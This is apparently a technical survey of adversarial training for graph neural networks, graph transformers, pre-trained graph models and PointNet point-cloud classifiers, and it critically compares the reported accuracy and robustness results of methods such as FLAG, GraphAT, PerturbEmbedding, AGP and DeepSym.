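Kong and colleagues conjecture that the type of data explains the difference. Node features often come from discrete sources, such as a list of the words in a paper, whereas pixel values are closer to continuous. In support, they found that FLAG also raises an MLP's accuracy on ogbn-products from 61.06% to 62.41%, so the benefit doesn't depend on message passing.

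They also added increasing amounts of random noise to Cora's features to make them more continuous. One-step adversarial training improved accuracy on the original features but reduced it as the noise grew. But the noise makes the features less informative too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of discreteness. They acknowledge that they have no theory to justify the conjecture.

In *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), FLAG lowered a GCN's accuracy from 76.7% to 75.5% on Citeseer and from 50.7% to 50.1% on Squirrel, although the features of both graphs come from words. The changes are small compared with the variation between runs, but they suggest that discrete features don't guarantee a benefit.

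Part of the explanation may be that noise reduces overfitting when labels are scarce. Yang and colleagues trained on about half of the nodes or more, whereas FLAG gained 2.3 points on ogbn-products with labels for 8% of the nodes. Varying only the number of labels would test this directly, but nobody seems to have done so.

### GraphAT and disagreement between neighbours

FLAG looks for noise that raises the classification loss. Feng, He and colleagues (2019), in *Graph Adversarial Training*, instead looked for noise that pulls a node's prediction away from those of its neighbours. Their method, GraphAT, chooses the noise on node $i$ as

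$$r_i = \arg\max_{\|r\| \le \epsilon} \sum_{j \in N_i} d\big(f(x_i + r),\, f(x_j)\big)$$

Here $N_i$ is the set of the node's neighbours, $f$ gives the model's predicted class probabilities, and $d$ measures the difference between two predictions. GraphAT approximates the maximum with one gradient step and samples between one and three neighbours per node. It then adds the disagreement under this noise, weighted by $\beta$, to the ordinary training loss.

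Suppose the model gives a paper an 80% probability of being about biology and gives its only neighbour 90%. The KL divergence between the two predictions is 0.044. Noise that lowers the paper's probability to 70% increases the divergence to 0.154, while noise that raises it to 90% reduces the divergence to zero. GraphAT adds noise that increases the divergence and trains the model to keep the paper's prediction close to its neighbour's.

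GraphAT's adversarial term doesn't use true labels, so the method can train on unlabelled nodes without the pseudo-labels that self-training needs. But it assumes that neighbours usually belong to the same class, which is often false in heterophilic graphs. When a node's class differs from that of its neighbours, GraphAT pushes the node's prediction in the wrong direction.

Feng and colleagues also tested virtual adversarial training (VAT), which looks for the noise that most changes the model's prediction for the same node. For labelled nodes, their version uses the true label instead of the prediction. GraphVAT combines both types of noise. The table gives clean accuracy for GCNs on two citation networks and NELL, a knowledge graph of 65,755 nodes.

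| Training | Citeseer | Cora | NELL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.3% | 81.4% | 61.2% |
| VAT | 72.4% | 79.3% | 63.3% |
| GraphAT | 73.4% | 82.5% | 62.3% |
| GraphVAT | 73.7% | 82.6% | 64.7% |

The paper's headline gain of 4.51% is GraphVAT's relative improvement, averaged over the three graphs. In percentage points, the average gain is 3.0 for GraphVAT and 2.1 for GraphAT alone. The citation networks had only 20 labels per class, and the gains were most consistent for nodes with one or two neighbours.

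Feng and colleagues tested robustness to feature noise. On Citeseer, noise of size 0.01 reduced an ordinary GCN's accuracy by 21.1% in relative terms, to about 55%. The GCN trained with GraphAT lost only 4.1%, which left its accuracy at about 70%. On Cora, the relative losses were 6.6% for the ordinary GCN and 1.6% for the one trained with GraphAT.

This shows that GraphAT resists the kind of noise it was trained on, which is a much weaker result than resisting a determined attacker. The test generated noise the same way training did, and it targeted disagreement between neighbours instead of misclassification. As with one-step training on images, a fairer test would use repeated gradient steps, here aimed directly at the wrong class.

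### When noise on neighbouring nodes overlaps

On graphs, unlike on images, the noise VAT computes to change one prediction also affects others, because message passing makes each prediction depend on the features of nearby nodes. If an algorithm computes noise separately for two neighbouring nodes and adds the results, the noise on features that affect both predictions may cancel out or exceed the budget, so it is no longer the worst case for either node.

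*Batch Virtual Adversarial Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Deng, Dong and Zhu, 2019) proposed two solutions. One generates noise only for a random sample of about 100 nodes that are far enough apart not to share features. The other optimises the noise on all nodes together over ten steps and penalises its total size. *Virtual Adversarial Training on Graph Convolutional Networks in Node Classification* (2019) also applied VAT to GCNs, with a variant that saves computation by restricting noise to specific elements of sparse features.

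Deng and colleagues included random noise in their comparison:

| Training | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCN | 81.5% | 70.3% | 79.0% |
| Random noise | 82.3% | 71.4% | 79.2% |
| VAT | 82.8% | 73.0% | 79.5% |
| Distant nodes only | 83.4% | 73.1% | 79.6% |
| All nodes together | 83.6% | 74.0% | 79.9% |

Random noise gave a gain of 0.8 points on Cora and 1.1 on Citeseer, compared with 2.1 and 3.7 for the best method, so choosing the noise adversarially seems to help. The evidence is limited because the random-noise results varied by about 2 points between runs. VAT's loss function also rewards confident predictions, which may account for part of the gain over an ordinary GCN.

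The effect of plain VAT is uncertain too. It raised accuracy on Cora by 1.3 points in Deng and colleagues' experiments but lowered it by 2.1 points in Feng and colleagues'. On robustness, Deng and colleagues showed only that their models' predictions changed less under the noise their own method generates. They did not measure accuracy under attack.

### PerturbEmbedding

Yang and colleagues proposed adding noise to a GNN's hidden embeddings, the numbers that represent each node inside the network. They argue that this approach, PerturbEmbedding, includes noise on features, edges and weights as special cases. For an edge change $\Delta_A$ in the first layer, before any nonlinear function, the argument is

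$$(A+\Delta_A)XW = AXW + \Delta_A XW = H + \Delta_H$$

The edge change therefore has the same effect as some change $\Delta_H$ to the embeddings $H$, but training on embedding noise covers it only if $\Delta_H$ falls within the noise budget. The false edge in the earlier averaging example moved the result by 0.4, so training on embedding noise of up to 0.05 would not cover it.

Yang and colleagues describe the method as perturbing every hidden embedding, but in their experiments they did this only for LINKX, a network that processes features and edges separately before combining them. For GCN and GAT, they added noise only to the first layer's output. They tested both random noise and adversarial noise, which a second network learns to generate while the GNN learns to resist it.

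The table shows clean accuracy for a GCN, averaged over five runs. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for random noise and the second for adversarial noise.

| Noise on | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Chameleon | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.3% | 76.7% | 87.4% | 64.6% | 50.7% |
| Features | 88.1% / 87.7% | 78.2% / 78.1% | 88.2% / 88.4% | 66.5% / 68.2% | 51.6% / 53.7% |
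| Edges | 87.7% / 87.4% | 78.5% / 78.0% | 87.6% / 87.7% | 65.8% / 66.5% | 51.8% / 53.2% |
| Weights | 87.6% / 87.6% | 77.9% / 78.3% | 87.5% / 87.8% | 66.4% / 67.7% | 53.1% / 51.9% |
| Embeddings | 88.1% / 87.8% | 78.0% / 78.6% | 88.0% / 87.9% | 67.9% / 68.5% | 51.1% / 56.5% |

Embedding noise was the best of the four in 34 of 42 comparisons across seven graphs and three types of GNN. Six of the eight exceptions were with the GCN. Embedding noise often beat feature noise by only a few tenths of a point, less than the typical variation between runs. The clearest advantage was on Squirrel, where adversarial embedding noise raised the GCN's accuracy by 5.8 points.

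Adversarial noise had no general advantage over random noise. For PerturbEmbedding, random noise was better in 11 combinations of graph and GNN, and adversarial noise in 10. This weakens the argument that these accuracy gains come from preparing a model for its worst case, although a stronger method of generating noise might have given a different result.

The comparison with earlier methods favours PerturbEmbedding, because Yang and colleagues report the better of its random and adversarial versions for each graph. One of the earlier methods, listed as VAT in their table but GraphAT in their text, lowered accuracy on Squirrel from 50.7% to 27.9%. If it was GraphAT, the drop is easy to explain, since Squirrel is heterophilic.

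Yang and colleagues present PerturbEmbedding as protection against attacks on both features and edges, but they tested robustness only to edge changes. They added random edges to two graphs, and used Metattack and PGD to change 5% of the edges in three graphs. They report that training with random noise helped against added random edges and that PerturbEmbedding did best.

The PerturbEmbedding paper doesn't describe any adaptive attack. PerturbEmbedding adds no noise after training, so the defended GCN is an ordinary GCN with different weights, and PGD could attack it directly. The paper doesn't specify whether the attacks did this or used changes designed for an undefended model, which would be a much easier test.

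### Whether robustness to feature noise carries over to edges

Robustness to edge changes doesn't imply robustness to feature changes, or vice versa. An MLP is immune to edge changes but not to feature changes. Label propagation without a GNN is perfectly robust to feature changes, as Mujkanovic and colleagues point out, but false edges can still cause it to misclassify nodes.

Matching the effect of a false edge can also take a large change to node features. In the averaging example, an attacker would have to add 0.4 to the feature of each of the three nodes in the neighbourhood, although the target node's own feature is only 0.2. Feature noise in training is usually much smaller because, as Feng and colleagues explain, the altered examples should resemble real data. A GCN trained on such noise also keeps its fixed filter, so it can't learn to rely less on false neighbours.

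Mujkanovic and colleagues found the opposite failure in SVD-GCN, an edge defence that removes fine detail from the adjacency matrix. Its creators had tested it against Nettack, which changes both features and edges but strongly favours edges, so the test revealed little about robustness to feature changes. When Mujkanovic and colleagues changed only the features, SVD-GCN was not much more robust than an undefended GCN, even though the attack was not adaptive.

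*TrustGLM* (2025) reports a similar split in systems that combine graphs with language models. Systems that relied more on text tended to be more vulnerable to text changes, while those that relied more on structure were more vulnerable to edge changes. One system, GraphPrompter, lost only 0.98 points of accuracy on a product network when the PR-BCD attack altered the edges. These systems had no adversarial training, so the evidence is indirect.

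PerturbEmbedding's edge tests come closest to a direct answer, and they suggest some carry-over at small budgets. But PerturbEmbedding adds noise to embeddings that already mix in the neighbours' features, so the results may not apply to FLAG or GraphAT. Defences against feature attacks are rare. *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (2024) introduced one called GCORN and found only a few others to compare it with. It also converted the features to continuous values before attacking them, whereas tampering with a real paper means adding or removing whole words.

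## Graph transformers and pre-trained graph models

Training against edge changes requires the gradient of the loss with respect to each edge. A GCN has this gradient because its formula also works with fractional edges, such as one of weight 0.3. Graph transformers often lack it because they use quantities, such as the number of steps between two nodes, that make sense only for whole edges. In the 2025 journal version of *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, Philipp Foth and colleagues replaced these quantities with continuous ones, attacked five transformers and then trained one of them on the attacks. This training improved the transformer's robustness far more than it improved a GCN's.

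Retraining a whole pre-trained graph network against attacks for every new task takes a lot of compute. A method from 2026 instead trains only a small addition to the network. Its reported gains are large, but they were measured against weak attacks.

### Encodings that block the gradient

In a transformer, every node can exchange information with every other node. The network computes a score $w_{ij}$ for each pair from the two nodes' features, and turns the scores into attention weights:

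$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{w_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{w_{ik}}}$$

The edges don't appear in this formula, so the network has to learn about them in another way. Most graph transformers use positional encodings, which are numbers computed from the edges that describe where nodes sit in the graph. The five transformers in the study differ mainly in this respect:

- Graphormer learns a number for each shortest-path distance and adds it to the score of every pair at that distance. It also learns a vector for each possible number of edges at a node.
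- GRIT uses the probabilities that a random walk from one node reaches another in a given number of steps.
- SAN and GPS use eigenvectors of the Laplacian, a matrix computed from the adjacency matrix. They work somewhat like coordinates for the nodes.
- Polynormer has no positional encoding, but some of its layers attend only to neighbours.

Graphormer has no learned number for a distance of 2.5 steps, and a distance that jumps from 3 to 1 gives an attack no useful gradient. Foth and colleagues set three principles for a continuous replacement:

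1. On any graph with whole edges, it gives the same predictions as the original model.
2. Between such graphs, its output changes continuously and has a gradient almost everywhere.
3. It adds little to the memory and time that the model needs.

### A fractional edge in Graphormer

For Graphormer, the replacement gives an edge of weight $a$ a length of $1/a$, so a full edge has length 1 and a missing edge is infinitely long. If the shortest path between two nodes has a fractional length, the model interpolates between the learned values for the two nearest whole-number distances.

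Consider four nodes in a line, A–B–C–D, and an attacker who may add an edge from A to D. Suppose Graphormer has learned the values 1.0, 0.4 and 0 for distances of one, two and three steps.

| Weight of new edge | Its length | Distance from A to D | Number added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 3 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.85 |
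| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The first and last rows match the original model, as the first principle requires. But until the new edge's weight exceeds one-third, the old route through B and C is shorter, so the distance doesn't change and its gradient is zero.

The number of edges at each node gives the attack a gradient. If node A has one edge and the attack adds a second with a weight of 0.2, A has 1.2 edges, and the model uses 80% of the vector for one edge plus 20% of the vector for two. This mixture changes as soon as the weight rises above zero. Removing an edge is easier for the attack, because an edge on the shortest route gets longer as soon as its weight drops below 1.

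### Random walks, eigenvectors and attention to neighbours

GRIT needs almost no modification because its random-walk encoding already varies continuously with edge weights. For example, if a node has two edges, with weights 1 and 0.5, a random walk takes the first with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3.

Laplacian eigenvectors are the hardest case. When two eigenvalues are equal, many different sets of eigenvectors are equally valid, and a tiny change to the graph can make a program return a completely different set. Foth and colleagues therefore estimate the effect of a change instead of recomputing the eigenvectors. If the attack changes the Laplacian by $\delta L$, an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ with eigenvector $u_i$ becomes approximately

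$$\tilde\lambda_i \approx \lambda_i + u_i^{\top}\,\delta L\,u_i$$

A similar formula estimates the new eigenvectors, but it divides by the differences between eigenvalues, so equal eigenvalues need separate treatment. These estimates are exact only for the unaltered graph, so once the attacker has changed whole edges, this replacement follows the first principle approximately.

SAN also computes attention separately for connected and unconnected pairs of nodes. The replacement includes every pair in both calculations, multiplying its term by the edge weight in the connected calculation and by one minus the edge weight in the unconnected one. A pair with edge weight 0.3 therefore counts at 30% strength in the first and 70% in the second. The same method works for Polynormer's neighbour-only layers.

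### How fragile the transformers were

With these replacements, Foth and colleagues could run PR-BCD, the block-wise attack on edges, against each transformer. The attack ran for 125 steps, then drew 20 graphs in which each edge was either present or absent, and kept the most damaging one. The attacker had full knowledge of the trained model. None of the test graphs appeared in training, but each test used only the first 50 of them.

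CLUSTER consists of synthetic graphs with six groups of nodes. One node in each group has a label, and the model must assign the others to their groups. The table, from the paper's appendix, shows accuracy when the attacker could change 1% of edges, or about 20 per graph. For the adaptive attack, it gives the lowest accuracy across several combinations of replacements.

| Model | No attack | Random changes | Adaptive attack | Adaptive attack, edges at labelled nodes fixed |
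|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphormer | 77.9% | 66.5% | 46.8% | 60.0% |
| GRIT | 79.0% | 69.1% | 44.1% | 65.3% |
| SAN | 76.1% | 65.7% | 53.9% | 62.9% |

Much of the damage came from edges at the six labelled nodes, which makes CLUSTER an unusually easy target. For small budgets, the transformers were still more robust than the message-passing networks in the comparison. Using more replacements didn't always make the attack stronger. Graphormer's accuracy under the adaptive attack ranged from 46.8% to 52.6% depending on which replacements were combined, so an evaluator should try several combinations.

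A more realistic test used two collections of news stories, politifact (political) and gossipcop (about celebrities). Each graph is a tree of users who retweeted a story, and the model has to decide whether the story is fake. The attacker adds real users from other trees, so the attacker can't invent a user's features, and the result must still be a tree. During the search, each added user is weighted by the estimated probability that they are connected to the tree.

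Changing 2% of the edges could halve a model's accuracy. A gossipcop tree has 58 nodes on average, so this is about one extra retweeter. With a 10% budget, Graphormer's accuracy fell from 98% to 38% on gossipcop and from 92% to about 67% on politifact. Random additions alone lowered Graphormer's accuracy on gossipcop to 61.5%. A plain GCN was considerably more robust than some of the transformers.

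SAN looked surprisingly robust on both collections, but this may be partly because the adaptive attack on it was weak. On gossipcop, SAN's accuracy stayed at 89.5% or higher under the adaptive attack but fell to 87.5% under the random baseline. On a third dataset, of Reddit discussions, changes designed for a GCN damaged SAN more than the adaptive attack did. Foth and colleagues suggest that the approximated eigenvectors may have made the gradients noisy.

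### Adversarial training of Graphormer

Foth and colleagues adversarially trained Graphormer, one of the least robust of the five, on the fake-news data. They trained a GCN the same way for comparison. They adapted "free" adversarial training, the image method that also inspired FLAG, and used each batch of graphs four to six times. The model trains on graphs with whole rather than fractional edges, unlike in the algorithm Xu and colleagues published in 2019.

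This training is slow partly because programs have to recompute positional encodings for every altered graph, when they would normally compute them once before training starts. The attack also has to process graphs one at a time, so a batch of 32 needs at least 64 times as many model evaluations as in ordinary training.

On both collections, adversarial training made Graphormer much more robust but helped the GCN little, and Graphormer ended far ahead. Foth and colleagues present these results only as curves, so Graphormer's exact gain can't be compared with GPRGNN's. However, their design avoids two problems that complicated the earlier results. The test graphs are separate from the training graphs, and every training graph has a real label, so self-training isn't used.

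They interpret the result as support for Gosch and colleagues' argument that adversarial training needs a network that can adjust its message passing. Graphormer can learn to give added users less attention, whereas a GCN can't. The explanation is plausible, but the two networks differ in many other ways, and the papers share three authors. The root of the tree holds the news story's features, which the attack doesn't change. Graphormer may therefore have learned to classify the story by those features and ignore the retweeters, much as GPRGNN learned to ignore edges. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and nobody seems to have repeated it with the other four transformers.

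### Adversarial prompts for a pre-trained network

Zhang, Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Robust Graph Fine-Tuning with Adversarial Graph Prompting*, started from a five-layer message-passing network that had already learned from 2 million unlabelled molecules. Their method, AGP, adapts it to a new task with prompts. A prompt here is a vector of numbers that the method adds to a node's features before each layer. Training solves

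$$\min_{P}\; \max_{E_x \in C_x,\, E_a \in C_a} L\big(G(X+E_x,\, A+E_a;\, \Theta^*, P),\, Y\big)$$

where $E_x$ is the noise on features, $E_a$ the changes to edges, and $C_x$ and $C_a$ their budgets. The pre-trained weights $\Theta^*$ stay frozen. Training changes only the prompts $P$ and a small classifier at the end, which Zhang and colleagues put at 2.6% of the parameters that full fine-tuning would update.

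A small network computes each prompt from the node's current features, so different nodes get different prompts. The network compresses 300 numbers to 64 and expands them again. The loss combines the errors on clean and attacked graphs with a penalty for differences between the two predictions, as in TRADES.

The training attack, JointPGD, changes features and edges together. It updates features the way PGD updates pixels, and edge switches the way Xu and colleagues' attack does. Its projection is simpler than theirs, keeping the highest switches that fit the budget and setting the rest to zero. With the earlier scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and a budget of one change, it would keep only the 0.9.

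The table gives average ROC-AUC scores on seven tasks that involve predicting properties of molecules, such as toxicity. Random guessing scores 50.

| Method | Share of parameters trained | No attack | Edge attack | Edge and feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 71.9 | 64.4 | 57.4 |
| GPF (ordinary prompts) | 0.01% | 71.4 | 64.4 | 53.6 |
| LoRA | 5.0% | 71.8 | 64.8 | 55.7 |
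| AdapterGNN | 5.7% | 72.2 | 65.1 | 58.5 |
| AGP | 2.6% | 73.3 | 72.4 | 68.9 |

AGP lost about one point under the edge attack and 4.4 under the combined attack, while full fine-tuning lost 7.5 and 14.5. AGP's advantage was uneven. On SIDER, a side-effect dataset, it scored 57.1 under the combined attack, only 0.6 points above the best alternative.

None of the other methods used adversarial training, so the table can't show whether adversarially training prompts works better than adversarially training weights. An ablation on BACE, one of the seven tasks, shows that prompts alone don't provide the robustness. With a loss on clean graphs only, AGP scored 54.5 under attack. With all three parts of the loss, it scored 78.1, and its clean score rose from 81.5 to 82.9.

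Zhang and colleagues also prove that for any given noise, there are prompts that cancel it exactly. The network adds up the features of a node and its neighbours. If a node has the feature 0.2 and its neighbours have 0.2 and 0.5, the sum is 0.9. If an attacker cuts the edge to the second neighbour, the sum falls to 0.4, and a prompt of 0.5 on the node restores it. (The prompt also reaches the remaining neighbour, so the proof has to solve for all the prompts together.)

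But the proof relies on choosing the prompts after the noise is known, which a defender can't do. In the first layer, AGP computes each prompt from the node's own features alone, so the prompt doesn't change when an attacker cuts edges. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the trained prompts will resist an attack.

### The strength of the attacks on AGP

The test attacks have large budgets but search them poorly. The feature attack starts from random noise of up to 0.8 and takes ten steps of 0.01 or less, so it can move each value at most 0.1 from its random start. The ten-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10, by contrast, can cross its whole budget. Zhang and colleagues also ran each attack five times and reported the average, whereas a real attacker would keep the most damaging result.

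The edge attack also seems weak, because AGP's score on the HIV dataset rose from 77.5 without the attack to 79.6 under it. The attack tries to raise the loss, which can rise without lowering ROC-AUC, but a strong attack should rarely improve the score by two points. The combined test attack is JointPGD, the same method AGP was trained on. An evaluation with many more steps, larger feature steps and several restarts would be more convincing.

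The choice of data raises another problem. Molecules in BACE average 34 atoms and about 37 bonds, so with an edge budget of 40% the attacker can change about 15 bonds. The result is a different molecule, if it can exist at all, and there is little reason to expect it to have the same properties. A model that keeps its old prediction may then be over-robust. Foth and colleagues left molecules out of their study because they considered attacks on them of little practical relevance.

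### Language models that read graphs

Some newer systems give a graph to a language model as a text description or as special tokens. No convincing test of adversarial training for these systems seems to have appeared by October 2026. *TrustGLM* (2025) tried it with the fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack that had proved inadequate for training image classifiers. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Olatunji, Boenisch and colleagues, 2025) proposed a different defence, which uses a language model to correct altered features and adapts existing GNN defences to protect the edges.

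The best recent evidence concerns how vulnerable such systems are. *ZeroGAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on graphs they had not seen in training. In relative terms, edge attacks lowered accuracy by 18.4% for models that predict with a GNN, but by only about 3% for models that predict with a language model. Attacks on the text lowered accuracy by 8.3% for the GNN group and about 21% for the language-model group. Existing graph defences didn't consistently help and sometimes reduced clean accuracy.

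Language models are probably less robust to edge attacks than the small drop suggests. *ZeroGAR* tested every model with attacks designed for a GCN, but Foth and colleagues found that attacks designed for a transformer usually did much more damage than ones transferred from a GCN. Individual models also differed widely from the average. Among the five that receive the graph as tokens, two lost about 14 to 15% under edge attacks, while the other three became more accurate.

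## Training PointNet against moved points

PGD needs as little adaptation for point coordinates as for node features, because both can change by any amount. An early study in 2019 used weak attacks and concluded that point-cloud classifiers are easier to defend than image classifiers. Under a stronger attack, an adversarially trained PointNet had only 16.1% robust accuracy, partly because of how it merges its points' features. Changing that step doubled its robust accuracy, and by 2021 a network that compares neighbouring points had reached 67.4%.

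### An early finding that did not last

In *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, Liu, Yu and Su (2019) attacked PointNet and its successor PointNet++, which processes small groups of nearby points before merging them. They sampled 1,024 points from each object in ModelNet40, a collection of computer-designed shapes in 40 classes. For the defence tests they kept 16 classes with distinctive shapes, such as airplanes and guitars, because even people struggle to classify some of the others.

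Most of the attacks move points along the gradient of the loss, either once or in ten steps. One version limits the total length of the change to the whole cloud, so a few influential points can move a long way. Another moves every point the same distance. Others keep each movement below the typical gap between neighbouring points, slide points along the object's surface, or move only a few of the most influential points.

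Their adversarial training averaged the loss on clean objects and on objects altered by the one-step attack with the whole-cloud limit. They compared this with simple filters. The best filter deletes outliers, which are points unusually far from their ten nearest neighbours. The table shows how often PointNet misclassified objects it had classified correctly before the attack.

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Outlier removal |
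|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| One step, whole-cloud limit | 39.8% | 7.3% | 4.6% |
| Ten steps, whole-cloud limit | 74.2% | 37.1% | 16.2% |
| Ten steps, movements below neighbour gap | 45.2% | 32.6% | 10.9% |
| Ten steps, along the surface | 4.3% | 6.8% | 2.5% |
| Ten steps, equal movement per point | 64.5% | 59.1% | 19.7% |
| A few influential points | 40.9% | 9.0% | 0.5% |

Adversarial training worked well against the attack used in training but hardly at all against an attack that took ten steps of equal movement. Liu and colleagues concluded that it doesn't transfer well to changes that are distributed differently. They were optimistic about defending point clouds mainly because of the filters.

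They explained the filters' success by PointNet's max pooling. A point that supplies no maximum has a gradient of zero, so the attack leaves it where it is. Once a filter deletes the displaced points, the untouched ones supply the maxima and still show the shape of the object. If all 1,024 points had moved by 0.05, the change would have had an L2 norm of 1.6. The one-step version of the equal-movement attack averaged only 1.2, which suggests that little more than half of the points moved.

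This reasoning assumes that the attacker doesn't know about the filter, and Liu and colleagues don't describe an attack that takes it into account. An adaptive attack later defeated DUP-Net, a defence that starts with the same kind of filter. The adversarial training had a different weakness. It used a one-step attack, which had already proved inadequate for images.

Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, dismissed the 2019 work as a preliminary study of naive attacks. Their own results show how much a one-step test can overstate robustness. An adversarially trained PointNet with max pooling classified 72.8% of objects correctly under a one-step attack, but only 24.3% under a 200-step version.

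### PGD on coordinates

Sun and colleagues let the attacker change each coordinate by at most 0.05, where coordinates range from −1 to 1, so every point stays within a cube 0.1 wide around its original position. This budget is 2.5% of the range, slightly less than the 3.1% that 8/255 represents for a pixel. Nobody had measured how much movement people tolerate in a point cloud, so Sun's team chose the budget by eye, judging that people could still recognise the attacked objects.

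Training used 9,843 objects from ModelNet40 and a seven-step PGD attack with steps of about 0.007. Testing used the other 2,468 objects and a 200-step attack with steps of 0.005. The test attack therefore searches far more thoroughly, so a model that has only learned to resist short searches will do badly.

PointNet with its usual max pooling had 80.5% clean and 16.1% robust accuracy after this training. An undefended PointNet in another of their experiments had 88.3% clean accuracy and 1.3% under PGD with the same budget. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy by about 15 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 8, a much worse trade-off than on CIFAR-10.

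### How pooling distributes the gradient

Sun and colleagues traced much of the problem to pooling. Image networks typically take the maximum of a few neighbouring values, such as a 2 × 2 square, whereas PointNet takes it over all 1,024 points. The example below has four points with made-up values for one feature. The last four columns give each point's gradient, which is how much the pooled value changes for a small change in that point's feature. The sorted weighted sum puts the values in descending order and multiplies them by learned weights, here 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05.

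| Point | Feature | Maximum | Sum | Median | Sorted weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Pooled value | | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

With the maximum, only point A receives a gradient. In a real cloud of 1,024 points, only one point receives a gradient for each feature, and the others get zero. Liu and colleagues saw these zero gradients as protection, because they don't show an attacker how to move those points. But during adversarial training, they also prevent the model from learning about that feature from those points.

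Sum pooling passes the same gradient to every point, which makes training smoother. But it also gives every point the same weight, so the network can't emphasise informative points, and all the attacker's small movements add up in the result. Sun and colleagues attribute the low clean accuracy of networks with sum pooling to this.

A sorted weighted sum avoids both problems. Every point receives some gradient, and training sets the weight of each rank. Because the weights belong to ranks, shuffling the points doesn't change the result. Weights of 1, 0, 0 and 0 would reproduce the maximum, and equal weights would reproduce the sum.

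### Why the median fails

PointNet with median pooling had the lowest robust accuracy of all, at 7.5%, even though a single extreme value can't move a median far. Soft Median, one of the strongest graph defences, relies on that same property.

In the example, only B and C have nonzero gradients. Raising B from 0.6 to 0.9 lifts the median from 0.55 to 0.70. After that, A takes B's place in the middle and raising B further has no effect, so the attack has to move another point. With the maximum, the attack can keep raising A, and each increase raises the maximum too. Moving the median a long way requires moving about half of the points, but the gradient is nonzero for only one or two of them at a time.

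An attacker who runs more steps can still do it, but seven steps of PGD are too few, so the model trains on weak examples and never learns to resist strong ones. Sun and colleagues confirmed that PGD needs many more steps to raise the loss with median pooling than with max or sum pooling. In a later test, accuracy with median pooling was still falling after 1,000 attack steps, while with the other types of pooling it usually settled after about 200. The 7.5% is probably too high as well.

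The min-max formula for adversarial training relies on an inner search that comes close to the worst case. A component that slows this search lowers the training loss but leaves the model vulnerable. Median pooling is one such component: among nine types of pooling, it had the highest accuracy under a one-step attack, 77.6%, and the lowest under a 200-step attack with momentum, 14.5%.

### DeepSym

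Sun and colleagues then designed their own pooling operation, DeepSym, which replaces the single weighted sum with a small network:

1. Apply a linear transformation to each point's features. The previous layer sets about half of the values to zero, and sorting a list with so many ties is unstable.
2. Sort the values of each feature across all points, from highest to lowest.
3. Feed each sorted list into a five-layer MLP that outputs one number for that feature. All features share the same MLP.

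The table compares DeepSym with other types of pooling in PointNet. It also gives robust accuracy for DeepSets and DSS, two other networks for unordered sets. FSPool takes a weighted sum of sorted values, with separate weights for each feature. SoftPool sorts whole points by one feature at a time and processes the top ones with a small convolutional network. Attention pooling learns a weight for each point, and the table shows the PMA version.

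| Pooling | PointNet, no attack | PointNet, PGD | DeepSets, PGD | DSS, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 80.5% | 16.1% | 21.8% | 21.5% |
| Sum | 76.3% | 25.1% | 24.8% | 25.3% |
| Median | 84.6% | 7.5% | 11.0% | 9.3% |
| Attention (PMA) | 73.9% | 25.4% | 20.9% | 23.9% |
| FSPool | 82.8% | 29.8% | 25.3% | 26.1% |
| SoftPool | 79.8% | 30.1% | 24.9% | 26.5% |
| DeepSym | 82.7% | 33.6% | 26.9% | 31.4% |

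DeepSym more than doubled PointNet's robust accuracy and also raised its clean accuracy by 2.2 points. The gain was smaller on the other networks. Sun and colleagues report an average improvement of 10.8 points over the default designs, but they count max pooling as the default for DSS, although they say elsewhere that DSS uses the sum. DSS gained 6.1 points over the sum version, which lowers the average to 9.6.

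DeepSym adds layers, but its advantage is unlikely to come simply from a larger network. The largest attention-based PointNet has 1.87 million parameters and 23.2% robust accuracy, while the PointNet with SoftPool has 0.36 million and reaches 30.1%. The DeepSym version has 1.41 million parameters, compared with 0.82 million for max pooling. It also takes 3.1 milliseconds per object instead of 2.2 and needs about twice as much memory.

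Sun and colleagues also ran attacks that use only the model's outputs. These did much less damage than gradient attacks, and DeepSym kept about 72 to 73% accuracy. If DeepSym only hid its gradients, these attacks would probably have done more damage than gradient attacks, so the result is some evidence that the improvement is real.

### More steps in training

In another experiment, Sun and colleagues trained on a 20-step attack. PointNet reached 47.0% robust accuracy with DeepSym, their headline result, compared with 40.5% with SoftPool and 18.5% with max pooling.

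Compared with seven-step training, max pooling gained only 2.4 points, while DeepSym gained 13.4. The stronger attack gives the model harder examples, but a network with max pooling can hardly learn from them. For images, Mądry and colleagues treated a good approximation of the inner maximum as the main requirement for adversarial training. PointNet needs that too, but it also needs the gradients to reach most of the points.

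The usual training code for PointNet also rotates objects at random, so that the network learns to recognise them from any direction. When Sun and colleagues turned off the rotation and trained with the seven-step attack, robust accuracy rose for most types of pooling, and they reported a 13.6-point lead for DeepSym. Their attacker doesn't rotate objects, so removing rotation from training makes the task easier without leaving the model more vulnerable to the attacks they tested.

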